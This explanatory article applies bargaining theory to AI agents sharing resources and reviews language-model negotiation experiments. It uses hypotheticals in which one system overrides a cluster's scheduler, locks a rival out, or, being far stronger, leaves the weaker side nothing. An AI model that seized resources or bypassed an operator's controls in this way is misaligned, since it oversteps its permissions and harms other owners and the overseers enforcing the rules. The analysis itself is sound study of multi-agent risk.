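# Cooperation and bargaining over shared resources among AI systems of different capability

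## What does it mean for AI systems to bargain over a shared resource?

AI agents are AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, usually for a person or firm, called the agent's owner here and its principal in economics. Agents with different owners increasingly draw on the same limited supplies, such as money, computing power, a shared codebase or the customers in a market, so what one agent gets depends on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other in this way. Game theorists have long studied how parties might divide such a supply and why they sometimes fail to.

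Suppose two AI systems, A and B, work for different companies that share a computing cluster. Tonight the cluster has 100 units of computing time free, which its operator will release only if A and B sign the same division of it. If they don't, the cluster stands idle and each system uses machines that its owner rents elsewhere, which yield 30 units for A and 10 for B. A is the more capable system, though "capable" can mean several things. Saying that A "wants" more units means that its choices tend towards more units for its owner.

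A split of 60 units for A and 40 for B beats the fallback for both owners, as do splits of 85–15 and 45–55. Both companies gain from a deal, but they prefer different deals. This makes it a bargaining situation, which Muthoo (2000) defines in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* as one in which the parties have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how.

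### Coordination, bargaining and conflict

Suppose instead that one company owned both systems and cared only about the total work done. A and B would still have to sign the same division, but any division of the full 100 would do. Game theorists call this pure coordination. The agents share a goal and only have to make their actions match, but they can still fail. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, ran simulations with two older language models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. The pair failed to clear the road for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 runs, although neither had any reason to block it. The researchers expect such failures to fade as AI systems get better at communicating. They do not expect the same when goals differ, and greater capability may then make things worse.

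Now suppose the operator hands out all 100 units whatever happens, and A and B just race to grab them. This is pure conflict, or a zero-sum game, because every unit A gains is one B loses, so no agreement could leave both better off than the race does.

Most situations lie between these extremes. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who ride separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins by avoiding Moriarty and Moriarty wins by catching him, the game is pure conflict. If both win a prize by choosing the same station, it is pure coordination. But if both win by choosing the same station, and Holmes wins more at one station while Moriarty wins more at another, they need each other but prefer different stations. Schelling called this a mixed-motive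 game, where "mixed" describes the relation between the players, who are both partners and rivals. The idea is apparently easy to miss. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalls that John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book about disarmament, had always thought conflict and common interest were separable until he read Schelling's book.

In a wider sense, used by Hammond and colleagues, "conflict" is any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is wasteful, meaning that another available outcome would have left one party better off and none worse off. A war counts, and so does a bargaining failure, such as the cluster standing idle all night because A held out for 80 units and B for 40.

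### Bargaining without haggling

Schelling uses "bargaining" to cover far more than negotiation over prices. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour, and its examples include wage talks, nuclear threats and taking the right of way from a taxi. His later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, adds traffic jams and the discipline of children. In all of these cases, one party's success depends heavily on what the other party decides.

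A and B could bargain in this sense without exchanging a message. If the cluster had no sign-off rule, A could start a large job at six each evening and see whether B backed off, and B could start its own at five. After a few weeks they might settle into a pattern that neither had proposed.

Schelling separated two parts of any bargain. One is the search for changes that help both sides. For example, B's jobs might be able to wait until dawn, when A needs nothing. The other is distribution, where more for one side means less for the other. Over a whole range of outcomes, each side would rather give way than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. If the alternative were no deal, A would accept 31 units and B would accept 11. At any split between those limits, at least one side would have settled for less, so "there is no resting place," as Schelling wrote. Since the logic of the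 situation doesn't determine a number, he looked for the answer in the parties' tactics.

### The basic terms, in units of computing time

The *disagreement point* is what the parties get "in the absence of any agreement" (Roth 1977, *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*). For A and B it is 30 and 10 units. Each party's part of it is also called its outside option. The *surplus* is what a deal adds, which here is 100 minus 40, or 60 units. Neither system will accept less than its outside option, so A's share must lie between 30 and 90 and B's between 10 and 70. These limits don't settle how they would divide the 60 units, and there are several competing answers.

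An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no other would make one party better off without making another worse off. A 60–40 split of 100 units is efficient, but a 55–35 split is not, because it leaves ten units idle that either party could use. An efficient split is not necessarily fair. Splits of 90–10 and 100–0 are as efficient as 60–40, though B would never agree to 100–0 because it would get nothing.

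A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose A and B each submit a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, A gets its fallback of 30 and B gets its fallback of 10. Demands of 60 and 40 form an equilibrium. If A asked for 61, the deal would collapse and A would get 30, and if A asked for 59, it would get one unit less. In whole units there are 61 efficient equilibria, one for each share from 30 to 90 that A might get, including 45–55 and 85–15 splits. There are also inefficient equilibria, such as both systems demanding all 100. Each then gets only its fallback, and neither can do better by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing over.

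In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the bad equilibrium is the only one. Suppose A and B have agreed to split the cluster 60–40, but the operator cannot see which system runs which jobs. Each system can keep to its share or overrun it with extra jobs. A system that overruns gains 10 units, but the other loses 20 because colliding jobs waste time.

| Units for A, units for B | B keeps to its share | B overruns |
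|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to its share** | 60, 40 | 40, 50 |
| **A overruns** | 70, 20 | 50, 30 |

If B keeps to its share, A gets 70 by overrunning and 60 by keeping to its own. If B overruns, A gets 50 by overrunning and 40 by keeping to its share. So A does better by overrunning whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both overrun and end with 50 and 30, when they could have had 60 and 40 by keeping to their shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Neither has to predict the other, so better prediction doesn't help them avoid this outcome. The outcome can change if the situation does, for example if they play repeatedly or if an operator can detect and fine an overrun.

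Another such change is a *credible commitment*, a binding restriction on one's own future conduct that the other party has reason to believe. Hammond and colleagues count an actor as bound when it cannot go back on its word or would lose something by doing so. If A and B could each lock their job queues at the agreed figures and inspect the other's lock, they would keep their 60 and 40.

The same device can also win a larger share. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would now lose money, because he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and forfeit $5,000. The seller, who can see the bet, must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. B's owner could do something similar by removing B's authority to sign for less than 45 units, proving this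 to A, and becoming unreachable for the night. A must then choose between 55 units and 30. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

### What "more capable" can mean

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), the founding paper of the mathematical theory of bargaining, set aside differences in capability. Nash assumed two highly rational individuals with equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. He also assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Any of these assumptions might fail for A and B, and it matters a good deal which ones do.

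If A is the better reasoner or negotiator, both owners should benefit where there are useful trades to find, but it is less clear that A will win a larger share. Schelling denied that intelligence or skill in debate is always an advantage, since a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. Experiments with language models give this some support. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), deals created more value when the models were more capable, but the split varied markedly with which companies' models faced each other.

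Power is different because it moves the disagreement point. Suppose A's owner rents more machines and A's fallback rises from 30 units to 50. A is no better at arguing than before, but it will now reject an offer of 45. Being able to wait has a similar effect. Muthoo notes that the more patient party usually gets better terms, and that poverty tends to make a party impatient. A might also be able to take units without a deal. If it could override the cluster's scheduler and seize 70 units, with 20 lost in the disruption and B left with its rented 10, the disagreement point would be 70 and 10, and the surplus from a deal would shrink from 60 units to 20.

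Bargaining also depends on what each system knows about the other. If A knows that B's fallback is 10, it can safely make an offer that leaves B 15. If A knows only that the fallback is either 10 or 40, B might reject the same offer, even though some other deal would have suited both owners. Knowing more doesn't always help, though. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a used-car seller who knows that the car is sound but can't prove it, and so may not find a buyer.

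Finally, A may be better able to bind itself, or to check whether others have. Schelling imagined a population in which only some people belong to a cult whose oath everybody regards as unbreakable. Only members can make a final offer, while everyone else has to haggle. A system that can prove what its code will refuse is in the same position as a cult member. Being able to check on others protects A from bluffs, but it also means that A learns of B's genuine commitments and has to take them into account. A party known to be out of reach of messages can be in the stronger position, since no message can deter it.

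An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, A could be a very good negotiator whose owner has no other machines to rent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the "ill-equipped" agent loses predictably when unequal agents negotiate, but an agent can be ill-equipped in any of these ways, and each needs a different remedy. A better model may make up for a lack of skill, but it helps much less when the owner has no good alternative to a deal.

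### Why aligning each system with its owner is not enough

Much research on AI safety concerns alignment, which in the narrow sense means getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal. Suppose engineers had solved this completely for both A and B. At a split of 60–40, B's owner would still want a 41st unit, which would have to come out of A's share. Each system would faithfully represent its owner, so the owners' disagreement would carry over to the systems. Hammond and colleagues go further and argue that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous outcomes even when their goals are very similar.

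In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that far more capable future systems could fail to coordinate even if they were aligned with human values. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so both were arguably aligned with human values in some broad sense, yet they came close to war. Torges doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid it. The analogy shows that shared horror at an outcome does not guarantee agreement on how to avoid it, but not how likely AI systems are to fail in this way.

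The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an introductory course, acknowledges that engineers could build friendly, generous agents, but notes the clear financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. Generosity can also make an agent less faithful to its owner. If A gives B's owner extra units that A's owner never wanted to give, A is less faithful to its owner by that amount. This conflict would ease if the owners themselves cared about fairness and meant roughly the same thing by it.

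Another reply is to build one system that serves both companies, which would remove the bargaining between A and B. But the companies would first have to agree on how the system should weigh their interests, and Torges points out that different agreements would favour different developers, so the companies would still have to bargain with each other.

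## When would a stronger system bargain rather than take, and what would the weaker get?

Until now, A has needed B's signature to use the cluster. Suppose the operator drops this rule, neither system has rented machines to fall back on, and either can try to lock the other out. A would win such a contest with probability 0.8, and the winner would get all 100 units. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units to crashed jobs and delays. A could try to take the cluster or offer B a deal.

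Political scientists face a similar question about states. War destroys things the two sides could have kept, so governments that can foresee the likely result should both do better by agreeing to something close to it without fighting. Yet wars keep happening. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what could stop even fully rational leaders from reaching such an agreement, and most of his answer also applies to AI systems.

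### Why there is nearly always a deal to be had

A gets 80 units from the contest on average and spends 10, so fighting is worth 70 units to A. By the same reasoning, it is worth 10 to B. A should therefore accept 70 or more and B should accept 10 or more, so both do better than fighting under any split that gives A between 70 and 90 units.

In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize, the range of shares for A that both sides would accept rather than fight runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width depends only on the costs, so a change in the odds moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.85 and each side's costs stayed at 0.1, the range would move up to 75–95% of the prize. Superior strength is therefore not in itself a reason to fight, though it means that A can demand more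 and B should concede more.

Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. There must be one true probability that A would win, and both sides must know that there is, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side can prefer a gamble to receiving its average value for certain. And the prize must be divisible finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. A ten-unit loss from fighting matters more when the winner has little use for the cluster, because losses count relative to the value of the prize. If both sides dislike risk, they prefer some deals to fighting even when fighting would cause no losses, because 80 certain units are better than a gamble that yields 80 on average.

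### Why they might fight anyway

Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties could fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal, or the thing they want may be indivisible. The AI Safety Book's *Conflict* gives much the same list for AI agents, with shifts in power as its main example of a commitment problem.

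Private information can prevent a deal because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would value the contest at 90 units, and no split of 100 could satisfy both.

Indivisibility seems the weakest of the three. Suppose that A and B want an administrator key that only one system can hold. Fearon pointed out that parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) added in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a contest is itself a lottery. A would win a contest for the key 80% of the time, and fighting would leave each side 10 units worse off. A random draw with the same odds avoids that loss, so both should prefer it. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, and a contest would still be worth 10 units to it. So the obstacle is that the loser can't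 commit to accepting the result, rather than that the key can't be divided.

### How a coming shift in power spoils today's deal

The commitment problem can cause a fight even between systems that know everything about each other. Suppose the cluster has 100 units free on each of the next ten nights, and whoever wins a contest keeps the cluster for all the remaining nights. Each side loses 50 units in a contest, whenever it happens. If they fight tonight, A can expect 750 units (80% of 1,000, less 50) and B can expect 150. Splitting the cluster 80–20 every night would give them 800 and 200, so both should prefer that.

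But B's owner has ordered a better model, which arrives tomorrow and will cut A's chance of winning from 80% to 50%. B could then expect 400 units from fighting over the remaining 900 (half of 900, less 50), so it would not settle for less, which leaves at most 500 for A. Even if B handed over all 100 units tonight, A could expect no more than 600 units from peace, against 750 from fighting now, so A fights tonight. B can promise to stick to 80–20 after the upgrade, but A has no reason to believe it, because B would get 180 units over nine nights by keeping the promise and at least 400 by breaking it.

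Powell showed that, in general, bargaining breaks down in this way when the amount one side could secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than the whole surplus from peace. In the example, B's fighting value rises by 250 units, from 150 to 400, while the surplus is only 100. If the new model raised B's chance of winning to only 30%, B's fighting value would rise by 70 units, and B could concede enough to A to prevent a fight.

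Fearon argues that the declining side in such wars attacks because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. A and B agree completely about the odds, both tonight and tomorrow, but this agreement does not remove the reason to attack.

This could be a bigger problem for AI systems than for states, since a new model or a delivery of chips can change their relative strength in a day, while armies usually take years to build. The computing power they bargain over is also a source of strength. If A uses tonight's 80 units to improve itself, it may demand 85 tomorrow. Fearon discusses Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. A war followed that both sides apparently wanted to avoid. In the theory, though, conceding a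 source of strength leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes the odds. The owners could reduce this risk by handing over computing time a little at a time.

The rising side can also limit its own advantage. B's owner could delay the upgrade, or give A some of the new capacity. European states once did something similar when they gained territory and let their rivals make compensating gains.

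### Striking first, standing guard and wanting to win

Commitment also fails when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose that A would win with a probability of 0.9 if it struck first, but only 0.65 if B did. A will now keep the peace only if its share is at least 80 units, and B only if its share is at least 25, which adds up to 105 units, more than there are to divide. Splits that give A between 70 and 90 units are still better for both than an open contest in which neither strikes first, but under each of them at least one system would gain by striking first. Repeated dealings don't help as they can in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because the loser may not survive to retaliate.

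Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had caused many wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have thought striking first was a huge advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. More plausibly, first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and make other problems worse. It is hard to know whether Fearon's doubt applies to AI systems that could disable each other's software in seconds.

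Powell added that guarding a peace can use so many resources that fighting is better, even if the odds never change. Over the ten nights without the upgrade, the best split that B would accept gives A 850 units. If A has to use 12 units a night to protect its share, it keeps 730, which is less than the 750 it could expect from one fight that got rid of B.

Better information would not prevent any of these fights, and sometimes it makes a fight more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which went to war after it became more confident about what Hitler wanted and concluded that he was an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

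Finally, fighting may not be costly by the systems' own standards. Suppose A and B each care only about how far ahead of the other they are. The contest leaves A 60 units ahead on average (70 against 10). A will reject any deal that gives it a smaller lead, and B will reject any deal that gives A a larger one. Only an 80–20 split satisfies both, so the range of acceptable shares for A shrinks from 70–90 to a single point. Training that rewards a system for beating others, rather than for doing well, might produce such preferences.

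Highly capable systems could still fight if power was about to shift quickly, if striking first gave a large advantage, if guarding the peace took too many resources, or if they wanted to win for its own sake. Greater intelligence does not obviously remove any of these reasons. A promise the other side could check would solve the problem in the upgrade example, but whether AI systems can make one is a separate question.

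### How theory picks one split

If A and B do bargain, they could settle anywhere between 70 and 90 units for A. A would get 90 if it could make a single final offer, and 70 if B could. Nash wanted an answer that did not depend on who happened to speak last. His method was to write down conditions, called axioms, that a reasonable answer should meet, and then to show that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states the axioms roughly as follows:

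- The parties reach a Pareto-efficient deal.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- Measuring one party's payoffs on a different scale makes no difference to the deal.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference either.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If A gets *x* units, the product is (*x* − 70) × (90 − *x*). It is 75 when *x* is 75 or 85, and reaches its maximum of 100 when *x* is 80, so the Nash bargaining solution is an 80–20 split.

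The proof uses scales on which disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the deal with the highest product of payoffs is worth 1 to each. If an available deal's payoffs added up to more than 2, a lottery that usually gave the (1, 1) deal and occasionally gave that one would have a product above 1, which is impossible because 1 is the highest product. So every available deal also belongs to a larger problem that allows all pairs of payoffs adding up to 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric between the parties, so the first two axioms select (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, removing the extra options doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) is also the solution of the original problem.

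When each party's payoff is simply the number of units it gets, as here, the rule gives each party its fallback plus half the surplus. In the earlier version of the example, the fallbacks were 30 and 10 rented units, so the split was 60–40. The ability to seize the cluster is worth 20 units to A even if A never uses it.

Bargaining skill matters less. The second axiom represents equal skill, and dropping it leaves a family of weighted rules in which one party can have more "bargaining power" than the other. With three quarters of the power, A would get three quarters of the 20-unit surplus and end up with 85 units. Even with all of the power, A could not get more than 90.

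The split also depends on how averse each system is to risk. Suppose that neither system has a fallback and the Nash split is 50–50. If B's benefit then changes to the square root of its units, so that each extra unit adds less than the last, the split moves to about 67–33 in A's favour, because B is now less willing to risk losing the deal. Kıbrıs explains that, under the Nash solution, a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

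### What happens if they haggle

Axioms describe the division the parties reach, but not how they reach it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the bargaining process as two players taking turns to propose a division. After each proposal, the other player either accepts it or refuses and continues bargaining.

Suppose that A and B have no fallbacks, and that the units become less useful to them as time passes. Each round of delay costs A 5% of whatever it eventually gets and costs B 10%. Economists would say that their discount factors, δA and δB, are 0.95 and 0.9. When A makes a proposal, it has to give B only as much as B could get by refusing and making its own proposal one round later. B's proposals work in the same way. If A keeps a share *x* when it proposes and B keeps a share *y* when it does, then:

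1 − *x* = δB × *y*  and  1 − *y* = δA × *x*

Solving these gives *x* = (1 − δB) / (1 − δAδB) = 0.1 / 0.145, or about 69%. A asks for 69 units in the first round, and B accepts immediately because waiting would get it nothing better. If B had made the first offer, A would have got about 66 units. So going first gains A only three or four units here, and most of its lead comes from patience.

Rapid offers would reduce the advantage of going first still further. If the systems could exchange thousands of offers in the time that one round takes now, A would get about 67% whichever system made the first offer. And if the two were equally patient, the result would approach the Nash solution, according to work that Kıbrıs describes. It is reassuring that two quite different approaches lead to the same split.

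The result is more extreme when each round of delay loses a player a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Rubinstein proved that if the player who makes the first offer loses less per round, it gets everything, however small the difference. An AI system that was slightly cheaper to run could in theory take the whole prize from an equally intelligent rival.

Real bargainers press their advantage less, and accept poor offers less readily, than bargaining theory predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that when bargainers had unequal discount factors, learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. The researchers had to allow for a bias towards refusing inequitable offers to explain how far opening proposals strayed from the previous agreement.

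### A case where the rules disagree

Two well-known alternatives to the Nash solution also give 80–20 in the contest for the cluster. The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which lead to a solution that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

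The rules give different results when the systems differ in what they can do with the units. Suppose A turns each unit into 1 unit of output, while B turns each into only 0.5 and can use at most 40 units. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

| Rule | Units for A, units for B | Output of A, output of B | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60, 40 | 60, 20 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71, 29 | 71, 14 | 86 |
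| Egalitarian | 20, 40 (40 idle) | 20, 20 | 40 |
| Maximum total output | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100 |

The Nash rule gives B 40 units, the most B can use. Without that limit, B would get 50. B's lower productivity doesn't affect the split, because halving B's output halves the product of the two outputs at every split, so the same split still has the highest product. A could produce at most 100 and B at most 20, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each about 71% of its maximum by splitting the units about 71–29. The egalitarian rule has each produce 20, because B can't produce more. This leaves 40 units idle, which A could use without reducing B's share, bringing the split to 60–40. Maximising total output gives everything to A, since A produces more with each unit.

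Much of the dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules is about the last of Nash's axioms. If B can use all 100 units, both rules give a 50–50 split. Lowering B's limit to 50 units removes only options that neither rule would have picked, and the Nash split stays at 50–50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split moves to 67–33, because B's best possible result is now worse. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's axiom with the requirement that a party should never end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's best possible result stays the same. The Nash rule can violate this axiom.

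The other two rules require somebody to decide that a unit of A's output is worth the same as a unit of B's. If A produces weather forecasts and B produces drug designs, it isn't clear who could decide that. Maximising total output also ignores fallbacks, so a party with any real alternative would refuse to take part.

Kıbrıs notes that such rules can be used to predict what rational bargainers will do or to advise an arbitrator. An owner who programs a system to follow one of these rules is doing something in between. If A's owner chose Kalai–Smorodinsky and B's chose Nash, A would ask for 71 units and B for 40, which together is more than the cluster has. Torges fears that independently developed systems could fail to agree in this way.

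### Would a far stronger system leave the weaker anything?

So far B has had a real chance of winning. Some AI safety researchers expect some future systems to be so much more capable than people, or than other AI systems, that the weaker side would have no chance. They argue that such a system would have no game-theoretic reason to give the weaker side anything if the weaker side had nothing to offer.

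Some decision theories recommend cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma when the other player reasons in the same way, since the two choices will then match. This has led some people to hope that very advanced systems would be cooperative in general. But a system that follows these theories cooperates because the other player's choice depends on its own, and it does better by exploiting a player who would cooperate regardless. A weaker party that can't tell whether the stronger one will keep a bargain is open to exploitation in much the same way, because its choice can't depend on whether the stronger one will keep it.

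Others reply that even a far stronger system would have reasons to bargain with a weaker one. Fighting might bring losses, the weaker system might have something to trade, and other powerful systems might be watching. Fearon's model lets us check the first reason with numbers.

| A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | Splits that both accept (A's units) | Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
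| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 70–90 | 80–20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 80 only | 80–20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90–100 | 100–0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90–100 | 95–5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 only | 100–0 |

If fighting becomes free but B still has a 20% chance of winning, B still gets 20 units, because its share comes from its ability to win. The costs of fighting only gave the two sides a reason to avoid it. Without those costs, A does as well on average by fighting as by signing an agreement, so it has no reason to prefer the agreement unless it dislikes risk. B gets nothing only if fighting is free and A is certain to win.

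If A is certain to win, B may get nothing even though fighting would hurt A. Suppose each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A would rather give B up to 10 units than fight, but B would rather surrender than lose 10 units for nothing, and A knows this. The Nash split gives B nothing. B gets something only if a contest would hurt A more than it hurts B, as in the fourth row, or if B can bind itself to resist. A weak party may also fight for its reputation. Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens, who fought much larger opponents in wars they were likely to lose, partly to show that they would be hard to subjugate.

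Gains from trade protect the weaker system better, but only while they last. If A can take all 100 units without loss, but B knows how to tune the cluster so that it yields 110, they have 10 extra units to bargain over. Under the Nash rule B gets five of them, however much stronger A is. But if A could do the tuning itself using one unit, B's help would save A only that unit, and B's share would fall to half a unit. A far more capable system would presumably be good at finding replacements for B's help.

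The argument from precedent depends on which other systems can see how A treats B. Suppose that leaving B five units means A gives up five, and that a third system, C, is considering a deal worth 100 units to A. A comes out ahead by sparing B if this raises the chance of C's agreement by more than five percentage points. C must be able to see what A did and must treat it as evidence of how A would behave towards C. If C is as strong as A, it may well decide that A's treatment of weaker systems is poor evidence of how A treats its equals.

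Timing is also a problem. Suppose A can't get into the cluster without B's approval, and offers B half of everything it later produces. Once A is in, B has no power left, and sharing its output would only be a loss to A. This is the upgrade problem again, with a much larger shift in power. B would need compensation before it approves, or some way to verify what A will do.

The sceptics seem right about the last row of the table. If the stronger system is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, and the weaker system, B, has nothing to trade, then bargaining theory predicts that B gets nothing, and precedent and promises can't be relied on to change that. A stronger system that cared about B might still leave it something, but because of its own values rather than B's bargaining position. The main disagreement is about how close future systems would come to these conditions. Even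 a small chance of defeat, or a small loss from fighting that falls mainly on the stronger side, would leave room for B to get a small share.

Today's agents are far from that situation, largely because they operate under other parties' authority. If the cluster's operator could detect a lockout and fine A 50 units for it, attacking would be worth 20 units to A instead of 70, and A would do better to accept any split that gave it more than 20. This would protect B even if B could not defend itself, provided that the operator could catch A and enforce the fine.

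## Do stronger AI models get better deals from weaker ones?

In the contest for the cluster, bargaining skill could win A at most the 20-unit surplus, but theory doesn't predict how much of it a stronger model would win in practice. The answer matters to a growing number of buyers and sellers. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Researchers have started to test this by having language models bargain with each other.

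A better model could help its owner in either of the two parts of a bargain that Schelling separated. If A rearranges the jobs to get 120 units of useful computing out of the cluster instead of 100, it has *created value*. If it talks B down from 40 units to 35, it has *captured value*. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) treat both as part of a negotiator's job in *PieArena*, a large-scale negotiation benchmark. B's owner might welcome a stronger counterpart that creates value, but not one that only captures it.

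Few experiments measure both how much value a model creates in a deal and how much of that value it captures. If the total gain is fixed, the experiment can measure only capture. If a model bargains with a copy of itself, the result may show how much value it creates, but not how it would fare against a stronger or weaker model.

### A market run by Claude agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Each person had $100 to spend. Anthropic's model Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. The interviews became the agents' instructions, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without checking back with anyone.

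Anthropic ran four copies of the market side by side. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants later met to hand over the goods. They learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after completing a survey.

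Opus did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are not trivial, since the mean price was about $20 and the median $12. Together, these estimates imply that an item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

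People also completed about two more deals when they had Opus. The price differences are gains at someone else's expense, since a seller's extra $2.68 comes from the buyer. The extra deals may be trades that a Haiku agent would have missed, in which case Opus created value. But the stock of goods was limited, so some may be trades that another agent would otherwise have made. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus was selling it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

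The participants hardly noticed these differences. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, while deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents might not realise they were worse off.

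The fairness ratings may only weakly support that conclusion. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, deals that favoured Opus as a seller would offset deals that favoured it as a buyer, leaving the average near 4. The rankings don't have this problem, but they come from 28 people. A couple of dollars on a second-hand book is also easy to overlook, and people might look more closely at the price of a house.

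Participants' instructions to their agents made little difference to prices. Some participants asked their agents to be nice to their colleagues, and others told them to lowball. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for that. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid no less than others.

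The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at one AI company, so they had little reason to exploit each other. Both models also came from that company. Participants were assigned models at random, but which deals took place was not random. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the price estimates might overstate how much better they haggled.

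Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, used books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could measure how well the agents represented them. For any two of those books, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. However, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly, so stronger negotiators may not improve it much.

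### Larger models against smaller ones

Project Deal compared only two models, while *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 products, including cars, electronics and houses. Both agents were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost, and only the buyer was told its budget. In a completed sale, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar less for the seller, so the discounts measure how much of the deal's value each side captured.

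More capable models generally got better prices, both as buyers and as sellers. The cleanest evidence comes from six models in the Qwen2.5 family, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators.

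Zhu and colleagues measured this against a baseline of deals in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. A weaker model paid 1–2% more when it replaced the buyer and took 7–14% less when it replaced the seller. The set-up may partly explain why weaker sellers lost more than weaker buyers. The baseline buyer got only about 6% off the retail price, so a weaker buyer could not do much worse without paying more than retail, while a weaker seller could drop its price as far as its wholesale cost.

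The toughest negotiators did not always earn the most. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but often failed to close, while GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit by better balancing profit per sale with closing deals. Holding out for a larger share can increase a negotiator's gain from a deal, but it can also prevent a deal that would have benefited both sides.

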